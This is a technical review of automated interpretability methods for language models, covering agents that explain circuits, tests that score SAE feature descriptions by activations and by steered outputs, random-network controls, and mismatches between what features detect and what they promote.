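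The agent began with attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten prompts. In each round it proposed several hypotheses and requested experiments, including some on prompts it had written. For head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it noticed that the head attended to the name of whichever person wasn't giving. It then replaced "gave" with "talked" and "listened", swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, which fits the published label "name mover head".

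Other claims in the same report were weaker. One, based on the patching results, was that the head encodes position rather than a name's identity. This is hard to reconcile with the report's finding that the head's output promoted one particular name almost exclusively. Another was that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which no experiment had tested.

The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, and GPT-5 judged which published explanation each description matched best. As a baseline, Claude described each component in one pass from the same kinds of evidence, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching. Both systems did fairly well, but neither consistently matched the published explanations, and the agent did not consistently outperform the baseline.

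The agent's extra experiments may still have been useful despite this result. The judge only had to choose among two to seven published explanations per circuit, so a more precise description earned no extra credit. In the year-comparison circuit, one published group contains only attention heads and the other only MLP layers, so the judge could probably have matched most descriptions from the component type alone.

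### Errors in the published explanations

Some disagreements may have come from errors in the published explanations. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of general text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

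The label therefore seems too simple as a general description of the head. It could still be accurate for the indirect-object prompts that Tigges and colleagues studied, because a head may behave differently on other text.

The box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. Its published analysis describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Over 500 prompts, one of these heads attended most to the right object on 90% of them, and another did so on 2%. A third head promoted a wrong object from the prompt on 66%. An agent that described these heads accurately would have lost marks for disagreeing with the published label.

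### Remembering the answer

An agent could also match a published explanation because its underlying model was trained on it. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results. It listed heads by layer and number, along with their functions. Its answer put 16 of the published circuit's 18 heads in the right groups, left out the other two, and added two wrong heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit, though with more mistakes.

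This recall was hard to see in the agent's work. Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly did not use the published terms, although one description from the one-pass system used "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published explanations perfectly. The recall therefore shows that Claude could have relied on memory, but not how much it did.

Informed guessing is a related problem. Claude said it didn't know the box-tracking circuit, yet it outlined an algorithm much like the published one, probably because there are few sensible ways to do the task. Choosing a more obscure circuit would not prevent such guesses.

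To find out whether the systems used their evidence, Haklay and colleagues added noise to the results of the indirect-object experiments:

noisy result = (1 − *α*) × real result + *α* × shuffled result

At *α* = 0 the systems saw the real results, and at *α* = 1 they saw only shuffled numbers. The accuracy of both systems fell sharply once *α* exceeded 0.7. They must have relied heavily on the evidence, because noise should have made little difference if they had been reciting the published circuit.

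Below that level, accuracy barely changed, which could be a sign of memory, but the real pattern may also have remained visible. If a head gives one name an attention weight of 0.81, then at *α* = 0.7 that name keeps a weight of about 0.24, while a random token gets about 0.57. If the shuffling differs between prompts, the larger peak moves around while the smaller one always falls on the person who isn't giving, so someone comparing ten prompts could still notice the pattern.

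The test also can't rule out that memory helped when the evidence was good. The agent was told to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it may have followed misleading results even when it remembered the right answer. With clean results, memory could have helped it choose between two hypotheses that both fit them. Repeating the test on an unpublished circuit would help show whether memory played a part.

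### Circuits with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 artificial circuits so that agents would rely less on memory. Each circuit comes from a short program, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Researchers had compiled the programs into small transformers, then retrained the transformers to resemble ordinary models in a way that kept each component's job known. Khan and colleagues left out the original collection's two indirect-object circuits because an agent might remember them.

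The agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and writes code to test it by intervening on the component. If the hypothesis fails the test, HyVE revises it and tries again, with at most three hypotheses per component. The table shows results with different underlying models and from a test on a real ten-component circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. "Role" is the share of components that HyVE assigned to the correct category out of five. Always choosing the most common category would score 44%.

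| Model | Role | Description quality | Task identified | Code ran | Correct on Llama circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | not tested |

Gemini did best at describing the artificial circuits and worst on the real one, which came from Llama. Some components in the Llama circuit have outputs that look important through the logit lens, but intervening on these components has little effect. Gemini often treated them as causes. The comparison is rough because it covers only ten components, but it suggests that good results on small artificial circuits may not carry over to real models.

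Running tests did help here. Without the validation step, Gemini identified 69% of tasks instead of 83%, and Claude identified 65% instead of 75%. Removing the step lowered the quality of component descriptions by at most 0.07. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, so it often had no result to learn from.

Correctly identifying an artificial circuit's task is poor evidence that an agent has examined the circuit, because the agent also sees five examples of the circuit's inputs and outputs and can guess from them. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing any steps. It intervened on the model in 15 cases and only observed it in 12. In the other 4, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. It still identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same Claude model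 (76.7%), though it did worse on individual components.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't need a human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They swapped the weights that determine where two heads read from, then separately the weights that determine what the heads write. The distance between the heads is

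distance = ½ (√*J*ₖ + √*J*ₒ)

where *J*ₖ measures the change in the next-token probabilities after the first swap, and *J*ₒ the change after the second. Each *J* is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. To compute it, they average the old and new probabilities, take the KL divergence of each from that average, and then take the mean of the two. The distance is zero if neither swap changes anything. They measured it for every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts.

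A silhouette score then shows how well a proposed grouping fits these distances. For a head whose average distance is *a* to its own group and *b* to the nearest other group,

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A head with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.3 scores 0.33. A negative score means that the head behaves more like those in another group. Averaged over all heads, the scores were as follows:

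| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-pass, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

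The agent's groupings were clearly better than random ones but usually worse than the published ones. As in the comparison with human explanations, the agent had no consistent advantage over the one-pass baseline. Its results varied a lot between runs, and its best groupings beat the published ones on three circuits. Researchers could use the score to choose among runs when no published answer exists. Groupings that scored higher also tended to agree more with the published ones in four of the five circuits, but there was almost no relationship in the fifth, Pythia-160M.

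Even the published groups scored no higher than 0.21 out of 1, so either those groups are imperfect or the distance misses part of what the heads do. Two heads in different layers might do the same job but need different weights, because information can take a different form at each depth, and swapping them would then change the output a lot. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output would change little, even if they had nothing else in common.

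The test also checks only the grouping, so an agent that put all the name mover heads together but described them as punctuation heads would score the same as one that described them correctly.

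## Scoring descriptions by whether they predict the model's output

Researchers score a description by turning it into a prediction about the target model and checking that prediction. Most scores are based on predictions about inputs. Feldhus and Kopf describe two goals for these scores: purity (the description covers only things the component responds to) and coverage (it covers all of them). Neither goal involves the component's effects, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran both an activation test and an output test on the same descriptions.

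### The two tests

In the activation test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated, neutral ones. The target model then processes all ten. The researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence and average it over each group of five. The description passes if

mean activation on matching sentences > mean activation on neutral sentences

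The team's blog version, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, gives the example of a feature that activates on dangerous requests, such as asking how to build a bomb, and promotes refusal. The description "requests for dangerous information" should pass the activation test, but "refusing to help" might fail it because sentences written from that description would be refusals, not requests.

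The test is lenient because a description can pass when only one of the five matching sentences activates the feature. If each matching sentence has a 20% chance of activating it and neutral sentences never do, the description passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. EleutherAI's feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", so the overly broad description "the word stop" would pass if one of the five sentences contained "don't stop". The neutral sentences can't reveal the mistake, because Gemini has instructions to make them completely unrelated. Liu and colleagues use a stricter version for their agent DAFI, in which a model also writes near misses that fall just outside the description and shouldn't activate the feature. A description has to be right on at least 80% of each kind.

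In the output test, the target model continues three openings ("I think", "We" and "The explanation is simple:") for up to 25 tokens each. It does this with the feature clamped to each of four values, two positive and two negative, which gives 12 short texts. The researchers produce two more sets by steering two random features from the same model. The judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the description and all three sets and must choose the matching set. Its instructions are to look for the description's words or themes, ignore writing quality, and avoid far-fetched connections.

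One feature had the description "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". Amplifying it produced texts about an opioid epidemic, a migration crisis and an invasion of worms in a barn. Negative clamping produced texts without this theme, including one about a pair of films from the 1990s and another that mostly repeated "I don't know". The negatively clamped texts were half of the judge's evidence for this feature, and they were of little use.

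### Correcting for guesses

A judge who picks a set at random is right a third of the time, so a raw score of 33.3% is worth nothing. If the judge recognises the right set for a share *k* of descriptions and guesses on the rest, the expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/3. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*s* − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

Activation-based descriptions of one group of Gemma-2 2B features scored 49.2%. Corrected for guessing, that is (0.492 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 24%. The best method scored 66.9% on the same features, which corrects to 50%. It seems to have given the judge a recognisable description about twice as often, although its raw score is only about a third higher.

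The guessing rate on the activation test is lower for SAE features than for neurons. If a description is unrelated to a feature, either group of sentences is equally likely to have the higher mean, but a tie counts as a failure. SAE features are inactive on most text, so both means are often zero. If that happened 90% of the time, an unrelated description would pass only 5% of the time. A neuron's activation is almost never exactly the same on two sentences, so its guessing rate is close to 50%, and a score of 50% that would be respectable for an SAE feature is no better than chance for a neuron.

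### Results

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, as well as 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. The SAEs covered the residual stream and the MLP layers. The output-based descriptions came from VocabProj and TokenChange, and most of the activation-based ones came from public catalogues.

The researchers also combined all three methods in two ways. "Pooled evidence" in the tables means that the describer saw the excerpts and both token lists and wrote one description. "Joined text" means that they simply put the three finished descriptions one after another. These are the pass rates on the activation test:

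| Features | Activation-based | VocabProj | TokenChange | Pooled evidence | Joined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, residual stream | 56.6% | 50.1% | 44.7% | 66.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemma-2, MLP | 50.4% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 55.7% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.1, residual stream | 30.3% | 18.2% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1, MLP | 56.4% | 20.2% | 25.4% | 62.7% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons | 85.6% | 71.2% | 74.0% | 86.2% | 84.9% |
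| GPT-2, residual stream | 44.4% | 23.7% | 25.4% | 60.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-2, MLP | 39.7% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 50.2% | 24.4% |

And these are the pass rates on the output test, before any correction for guessing:

| Features | Activation-based | VocabProj | TokenChange | Pooled evidence | Joined text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, residual stream | 49.2% | 56.5% | 54.9% | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Gemma-2, MLP | 35.1% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 48.7% | 49.9% |
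| Llama-3.1, residual stream | 71.8% | 64.2% | 72.0% | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.1, MLP | 49.6% | 48.2% | 53.1% | 51.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct, neurons | 36.9% | 45.8% | 43.8% | 41.8% | 44.6% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 44.1% | 42.8% | 43.4% | 47.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-2, MLP | 34.0% | 38.3% | 36.5% | 37.1% | 37.2% |

The 95% margins of error range from 1.3 to 2.9 points. Of the three single methods, the activation-based one did best on the activation test in every group, by 6.5 to 33 points. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the output-based methods win just as consistently on the output test, but their results are more mixed. VocabProj beat activation-based descriptions in four of the seven groups and clearly lost to them in Llama's residual stream. TokenChange was ahead in six groups, though by only 0.2 points in one of them. The clearest gains were for Gemma-2 and for the neurons.

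Combining methods helped more reliably. On the activation test, pooled evidence scored higher than any single method in all seven groups, although its lead on the neurons was negligible. On the output test, joined text beat the best single method in five groups, but the gain was clearly larger than the margins of error only for Gemma-2. The two kinds of evidence seem to complement each other. For the business feature that promotes "war", a combined description could mention both competition and war, so part of it would match on each test.

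Joined text may have an advantage partly because a judge who reads three descriptions has three chances to find one that matches the right set. It also gives the judge more chances to match a wrong set, but that should matter less when the wrong sets come from unrelated features. Joining three activation-based descriptions, each written from different excerpts, would show how much of the advantage comes from the extra chances.

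For the neurons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues also scored descriptions from the research group Transluce, whose pipeline writes several activation-based descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts activations. These descriptions scored 89.8% on the activation test, the highest of any method, but only 39.0% on the output test. Selecting descriptions by how well they predict activations did little to make them better at describing the neurons' effects on output.

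MLP features did much worse on the output test than residual-stream features. After the correction for guessing, joined text scored 25% for Gemma-2's MLP features and 50% for its residual-stream features. Activation-based descriptions of the same MLP features scored less than 3%, not distinguishable from zero. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP layers change the residual stream gradually, which makes them harder to steer. However, they chose clamping values that should change the next-token probabilities by a similar amount for every feature. MLP features may need more extreme values to reach that target, and the resulting text may then be harder to describe.

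A good description can also fail because steering the feature has no recognisable effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features with high input scores and low output scores had no visible effect on the generated text. The judge still has to choose a set for such a feature, so even a perfect description would pass only about a third of the time.

### Reviving "dead" features

An output-based description can also suggest inputs that might activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such descriptions to activate 62% of the supposedly dead features in Gemma-2 2B's residual stream (491 features) and 9.1% of those in its MLP layers (85). They had taken 1,850 of these features from the Neuronpedia catalogue, half from each location, but 491 is 62% of about 790 rather than 925, so some residual-stream features were presumably left out of the count.

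They made up to 1,600 attempts per feature. Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the descriptions, and the other 1,450 prompts were tokens from VocabProj and TokenChange, alone or in random combinations of up to 32. A feature counted as revived if any prompt activated it. With so many attempts, a small chance of success on each one is enough. If prompts succeed independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

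1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶⁰⁰

This reaches 62% when *p* is only 0.06%, or six prompts in 10,000.

Ordinary text probably wouldn't activate these features even that often. The catalogue's scan covered about 3.2 million tokens, and a feature that activated on none of them is unlikely to activate on more than about one ordinary token in a million. But in 73% of the revivals, the prompt was a single token after the marker that begins every text, rather than ordinary text. Some features may respond to many isolated tokens in that position, whatever the tokens mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report a baseline using random tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

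The sentences, which activated 70 features (3.8% of the original sample), are better evidence. If they averaged 15 tokens, 150 of them would contain about 2,250 tokens and, at one activation per million tokens, would activate about 0.2% of features by chance. This comparison is rough because sentences from Gemini may differ from the catalogue's text in other ways. Giving each feature the prompts written for a different feature would be a better control and would take no more compute than the original experiment.

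The narrower claim that these features aren't dead doesn't need a baseline, because a single activation is enough to establish it. The low rate in MLP layers also shows that 1,600 attempts aren't enough to activate every feature, although MLP features may be harder to activate with any prompt.

### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues score output descriptions without making a judge choose between sets. Their method, intervention scoring, measures how much easier a description is to predict after reading steered text than after reading ordinary text. For a description *z*, the score is

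*S* = average of log *p*(*z* | steered text) − average of log *p*(*z* | ordinary text)

where *p* is the probability that a scoring model gives to the words of the description. For each prompt, the target model writes one text with the intervention and one without. If the scoring model gives "words about war" a probability of 1 in 100 after the steered text and 1 in 1,000 after the ordinary one, that prompt contributes log 10, or 2.3. A score of zero means that steering made the description no easier to predict.

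This score needs no correction for guessing, and it can show that one description fits better than another when both would pass the three-way test. But it compares steered text with unsteered text, so the description "repetitive and incoherent writing" could score well for any feature when steering damages the output. In the three-way test, that description would fit all three sets. Paulo and colleagues compare scores only at a fixed KL divergence, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

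They tested the method on features from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, using a randomly initialised SAE and a trained SAE with descriptions assigned to features at random as controls. Real features with their own descriptions scored higher than either control, and the gap between real and random features grew with stronger interventions.

Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, which measure whether a description predicts the tokens that activate a feature. Each feature had two descriptions, one written from activating excerpts for the fuzzing score and one from steered text for the intervention score. Features that are hard to describe from their inputs are therefore, on average, slightly easier to describe from their outputs. The reputation feature mentioned earlier is one example. The correlation doesn't show that improving a description on one test makes it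 worse on the other, and pooled evidence often improved both of the scores that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used.

### Early evidence from neurons

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran a causal test on GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions scored well on activations. They used tasks that depend on the described concept and that the model always gets right. For a neuron described as responding to years, the prompt might be "The year after 2023 is". They then used activation patching to give the neuron the value it takes on the same prompt with "college" in place of "2023". If the neuron carries the information that the word is a year, the model should stop answering "2024". They found little or no such effect.

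Like ablation, this test can miss a neuron's contribution if other neurons carry the same information. The result is strong evidence against treating these neurons as the place where GPT-2 XL stores a concept, but weaker evidence that they contribute nothing.

The study's activation results were also discouraging. The descriptions' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged 0.56. Among these highly rated neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so a higher rating did not indicate a more accurate description.

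They also tried predicting a concept from several neurons at once, by training a weighted sum of their activations. The F1 score was 0.73 with 16 neurons whose descriptions resembled the concept, and 0.69 with 16 neurons chosen at random from one layer. Most of the score therefore seems to come from fitting the weights rather than from the descriptions.

### How far to trust the judge

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their output test "fairly noisy". Averages over thousands of features are still informative, but a single pass is weak evidence about one feature, because a worthless description passes a third of the time. Repeating the test with new random features as controls would make chance passes less likely, since a judge who was guessing would choose correctly at least four times out of five only about 4.5% of the time.

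Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini's judgement by having three graduate students take the output test on 100 features. They set aside one student at a time and compared how well that student and the model each agreed with the other two. The model agreed better in all three comparisons (*p* = 0.03), but the procedure gives it an allowance of 0.15 because a model is much cheaper than a graduate student. The result therefore supports using the model as a substitute for people but does not show that it outperformed them, although the researchers conclude that it did.

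In a second check, six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features. Their ratings followed the same overall pattern as the tests, although VocabProj did slightly worse on outputs than expected. The researchers suggest this may be because people find it hard to notice subtle changes across many short texts. Alternatively, the automated test may score lists of keywords too highly, since the judge is instructed to look for literal words.

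Gur-Arieh and colleagues also report that the output-based and combined methods are sensitive to the instructions given to the describer, although several alternative prompts for VocabProj brought no significant improvement. A gap of two or three points between methods could easily reflect the quality of the prompts.

A more basic weakness is that the wrong answers are too easy to rule out. The control texts come from random features, so "conflict" would identify the business feature's steered texts just as well as "war" would, as long as neither control is about fighting. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that many descriptions don't distinguish a feature from others with similar vectors, and they suggest using such features as counterexamples when scoring activations. The output test could likewise take its control texts from the two most similar features. Scores would probably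 fall, but a pass would then show that the description is specific.

### When the evidence and the test overlap

A description can have an unfair advantage if it is tested with the same procedure that produced it. TokenChange clamps a feature to find out which tokens it promotes, and the output test clamps the same feature and checks for those words. If clamping has an effect that the feature never has in ordinary use, such as the toy "war" feature promoting "butter" at high strength, a description based on that effect could still pass. Activation-based descriptions can have a similar advantage on the activation test.

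The advantage seems to be small in practice for TokenChange. VocabProj does not steer the model, yet it scored higher than TokenChange on the output test in three of the seven groups. TokenChange also measures logits on passages from the Pile, while the test uses new continuations of three short openings. SAEExplainer is a clearer case, because its output scores rose even though its training used only activations.

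The overlap is much greater for DAFI, because the agent revises its descriptions against the same output score later used to grade them. Liu and colleagues checked the grading by having a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rescore the final output descriptions, and its pass-or-fail decisions matched the original ones 87.1% of the time. But at least 215 of the 250 features (86%) had passed the first time, so if the rescored descriptions passed at a similar rate, a judge that passed everything would have agreed about as often. The second judge also saw the same logit changes as the first, so the overlap remained.

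A better check would be to write the description from one set of prompts and clamping strengths, then test it on other prompts with the feature set to activations it reaches in ordinary text. Descriptions of clamping artefacts should fail this test.

### Random networks

If a score measures what a model has learned, it should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for activation-based scores in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version, they kept the original token vectors and word-scoring matrix. They also tested the models as they were before training. They then trained new SAEs on each network's activations and had Llama-3.1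 70B describe and score 100 features per SAE.

In many settings, the fuzzing scores for random networks were surprisingly close to those for trained networks, especially in larger models. In the smallest models, trained networks still scored noticeably higher. The random networks' scores were much further from those of a control in which every token got a new random vector each time it appeared. Descriptions for the control scored close to chance, so the scoring pipeline doesn't give every description a high score.

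The likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. The word "war" enters the network as the same vector every time, and an SAE can still recognise it after it passes through random layers. The SAE then learns a feature that activates on "war", a describer writes "the word war", and the description scores well because it is true. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those of trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers.

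A correct description of something trivial can therefore get a high activation score. Heap and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean SAEs find nothing more in trained models. They tested one family of models with one describer and compared average scores, which can hide differences between individual features.

The random SAE that Paulo and colleagues used is a different control, because its target model was fully trained. It had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained SAE and 0.51 for randomly assigned descriptions. Activation scores are evidently much better at detecting an untrained SAE than an untrained target model.

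Researchers still use such scores to compare models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.866 for descriptions of neurons in a model designed to be interpretable, and 0.565 for a small conventional model. Guessing would give 0.5, so on a scale from guessing (0%) to perfect accuracy (100%), the scores are 73% and 13%. The random-network result doesn't explain this large difference. But the scores can't show whether the easily described neurons do more than detect particular words.

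It is still unclear whether output tests would do better. Heap and colleagues report no steering or output test on their random networks, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues used only trained target models. An activation-based description would probably fail such a test, because a random network that responds to "war" has not learned to write about war. But the failure would be hard to interpret, because random networks produce nonsense and the judge may not recognise anything in any of the three sets.

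TokenChange might even pass with a random network, because clamping a feature there still raises the logits of some tokens. Those tokens would then appear more often in the steered text, and a description that named them would match. Random directions in a trained model may be a more useful control, because the steered text stays readable. Many such directions had consistent effects in the experiments by Danilov and colleagues, so some descriptions of these directions would probably pass the output test too.

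## When what activates a component differs from what it does

An SAE feature's encoder vector determines when it activates, and its decoder vector determines what it then adds to the residual stream. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, call these reading and writing, and argue that either can be meaningful without the other. SAE training does not require a feature to promote the same words that activate it. The business feature, for example, promotes "war". Other features promote different words in different contexts, or mainly affect what later layers do.

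Collecting more text that activates the component doesn't solve this problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* points out that ordinary prompts only show how the output responds to the kinds of variation those prompts contain. Two models could therefore behave identically on all of those prompts and still respond differently to steering. In the median case the paper examined, nearly all of the average steering edit lay in directions along which the observed activations never varied.

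### Features that work through later layers

In an attention head, each position has a query and a key, and the weight that one position gives another grows exponentially with how well the query matches the key. A feature's vector can change the query or the key. For example, a feature might activate on whoever is receiving something in a story, and raise the match between that position's key and the query of a head in the next layer by 2. The position's weight relative to every other position would then rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. If the head copies names, the model would become more likely to write "Mary" in one story and "Ahmed" in another. Vocabulary projection would miss both names, and so would TokenChange, because it averages over many texts.

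Liu and Deng calculate such effects on queries and keys directly from the weights, and find that features in the middle layers take part in attention the most. They also count the features that clearly promote particular words. To qualify, a feature's ten highest-scoring tokens must have similar spellings and similar token vectors in the model, and its scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of features per layer qualified in Gemma-2 2B and 26% in Gemma-2 9B. The share with a recognisable theme must be higher, because a feature that promotes "war", "battle" and "troops" would probably fail the spelling requirement.

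For the features that qualified, the projected words were a good guide to real effects. Removing one of these features changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing a feature of the same size that had no coherent word list changed its top token's logit by only 0.02 to 0.13.

### One hundred features compared by hand

Gur-Arieh and colleagues manually compared activation-based and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features in Gemma-2 2B, half from MLP layers and half from the residual stream, to see how often the two kinds of description differ.

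| Relation | Share | Activation-based description | VocabProj description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling | Storytelling genres, especially horror and suspense |
| Complementary | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks and months |
| More general on the output side | 23% | A more specific topic | Birdwatching and ornithology |
| Unrelated | 13% | Notable places, organisations and events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalisation |

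The complementary descriptions make sense together, like the two sides of the "election year" feature. Even the unrelated pair may be connected. TokenChange described the feature in that pair in terms of the word "general", which appears in the names of many organisations and offices, such as "General Motors" and "attorney general". If the feature mainly promotes that word, the description about self-reflection is probably a misreading of the token list.

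With 100 features, the margin of error is about 10 points for the 41% and 7 points for the 13%. The selection of descriptions is a bigger problem, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered only those that had passed both the activation test and the output test. The description "competition between companies" would usually fail the output test for the business feature, so the comparison tends to leave out the clearest mismatches.

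The selection was also strict. At the pass rates from the main experiments on Gemma-2 2B, at most half of the residual-stream features and a fifth of the MLP features could have qualified, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for all features. The true figure could be anywhere below that, because many of the excluded descriptions may have been bad. Lucky guesses by the judge may also explain some of the unrelated pairs.

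### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* measures the difference without using descriptions. For each feature, it takes the 20 tokens that score highest under vocabulary projection and compares both the feature's inputs and its effects with this list. The input score uses the most strongly activating token from each of 20 to 100 sentences:

input score = activating tokens that are on the list / all activating tokens

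For the output score, the researchers give the model the words "In my experience," and amplify the feature by ten times the highest activation of any feature at that point. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest:

output score = *P*(steered) − *P*(unsteered), where *P* = (1 − *r* / |*V*|) *p*

Here *r* is the token's rank, *p* is its probability and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 lowers *P* by only 0.4%. The score is therefore close to the rise in probability. If steering raised "war" from 1% to 86%, the output score would be about 0.85.

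One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 2B activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it produced a sentence about a girl with "her hair a mess".

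The researchers scored 100 random features per layer in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Most were near zero on at least one score, and only a few were high on both. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low. Features that scored high on both often promoted a word that commonly follows the one they detected. One responded to "contact" and made the model write "lenses", and another responded to "mission" and made it write "statement".

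The input score measures whether a feature promotes the words it detects, so a low score doesn't mean that the feature's inputs are hard to describe. The business feature would score zero because "competition" is not on its list of war words, although that word describes its inputs well. Few late features promote the words they detect, which isn't surprising because text seldom repeats a word straight away.

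The pattern across layers may also depend on the model. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the next token, so a feature that represents the input "primary" also seems to promote "primary". Llama-3.1 uses separate matrices. Liu and Deng found that projecting the decoder vector gave clear words for almost no features in its early layers, but comparing the encoder vector with the input token vectors gave clear words for many. Those features would probably have low input scores even though they detect particular words.

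### Choosing features by their output score

The researchers tested whether the output score helps with steering by counting how often a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in steered text. With no filter, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6 per text. It rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The filter also helped when they used only features from later layers, so it does more than exclude early ones. But this test favours the output score, because both use the same list of tokens.

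AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent check. A language model rates from 0 to 2 how well each text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction, and the benchmark combines the three ratings. These are the results for Gemma-2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
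| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting instead of steering | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The researchers report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published figures, but compared with their own unfiltered run, the strictest filter improved the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31. The filtered averages cover only the features that remain, so filtering doesn't help a user whose concept belongs to a rejected feature. Asking the model to write about the concept still worked about twice as well.

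Choosing a late layer doesn't guarantee that steering will work. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features of a 9-billion-parameter model at a wide range of steering strengths. Only 2.7% of the features in layer 20 failed to respond within that range, compared with 46% in layer 36. Late features may have clearer effects but need stronger steering, so both results could be right. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that activation statistics alone are not the best way to choose features for steering.

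### When only the label is wrong

Sometimes a feature's inputs and effects match each other but not its label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a feature in layer 29 of Llama-3.1 8B that a catalogue labelled "references to coffee". It activates on the letters "coff" in both "coffee" and "coffin". Strongly suppressing it made the model complete a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled "Morocco" similarly responded to "mor" in words such as "morsel". Amplifying it made the model name Morocco as a North African country, but also made it write "morning" repeatedly in a text about someone's day.

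The label "References to coffee" probably came from a sampling problem. Coffee is mentioned far more often than coffins, so the describer's excerpts may not have included the word "coffin". The same catalogue labels a layer 1 feature "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", so a describer can evidently find the pattern when the excerpts include both. Vocabulary projection might also have revealed the mistake if "coffin" was among the top tokens.

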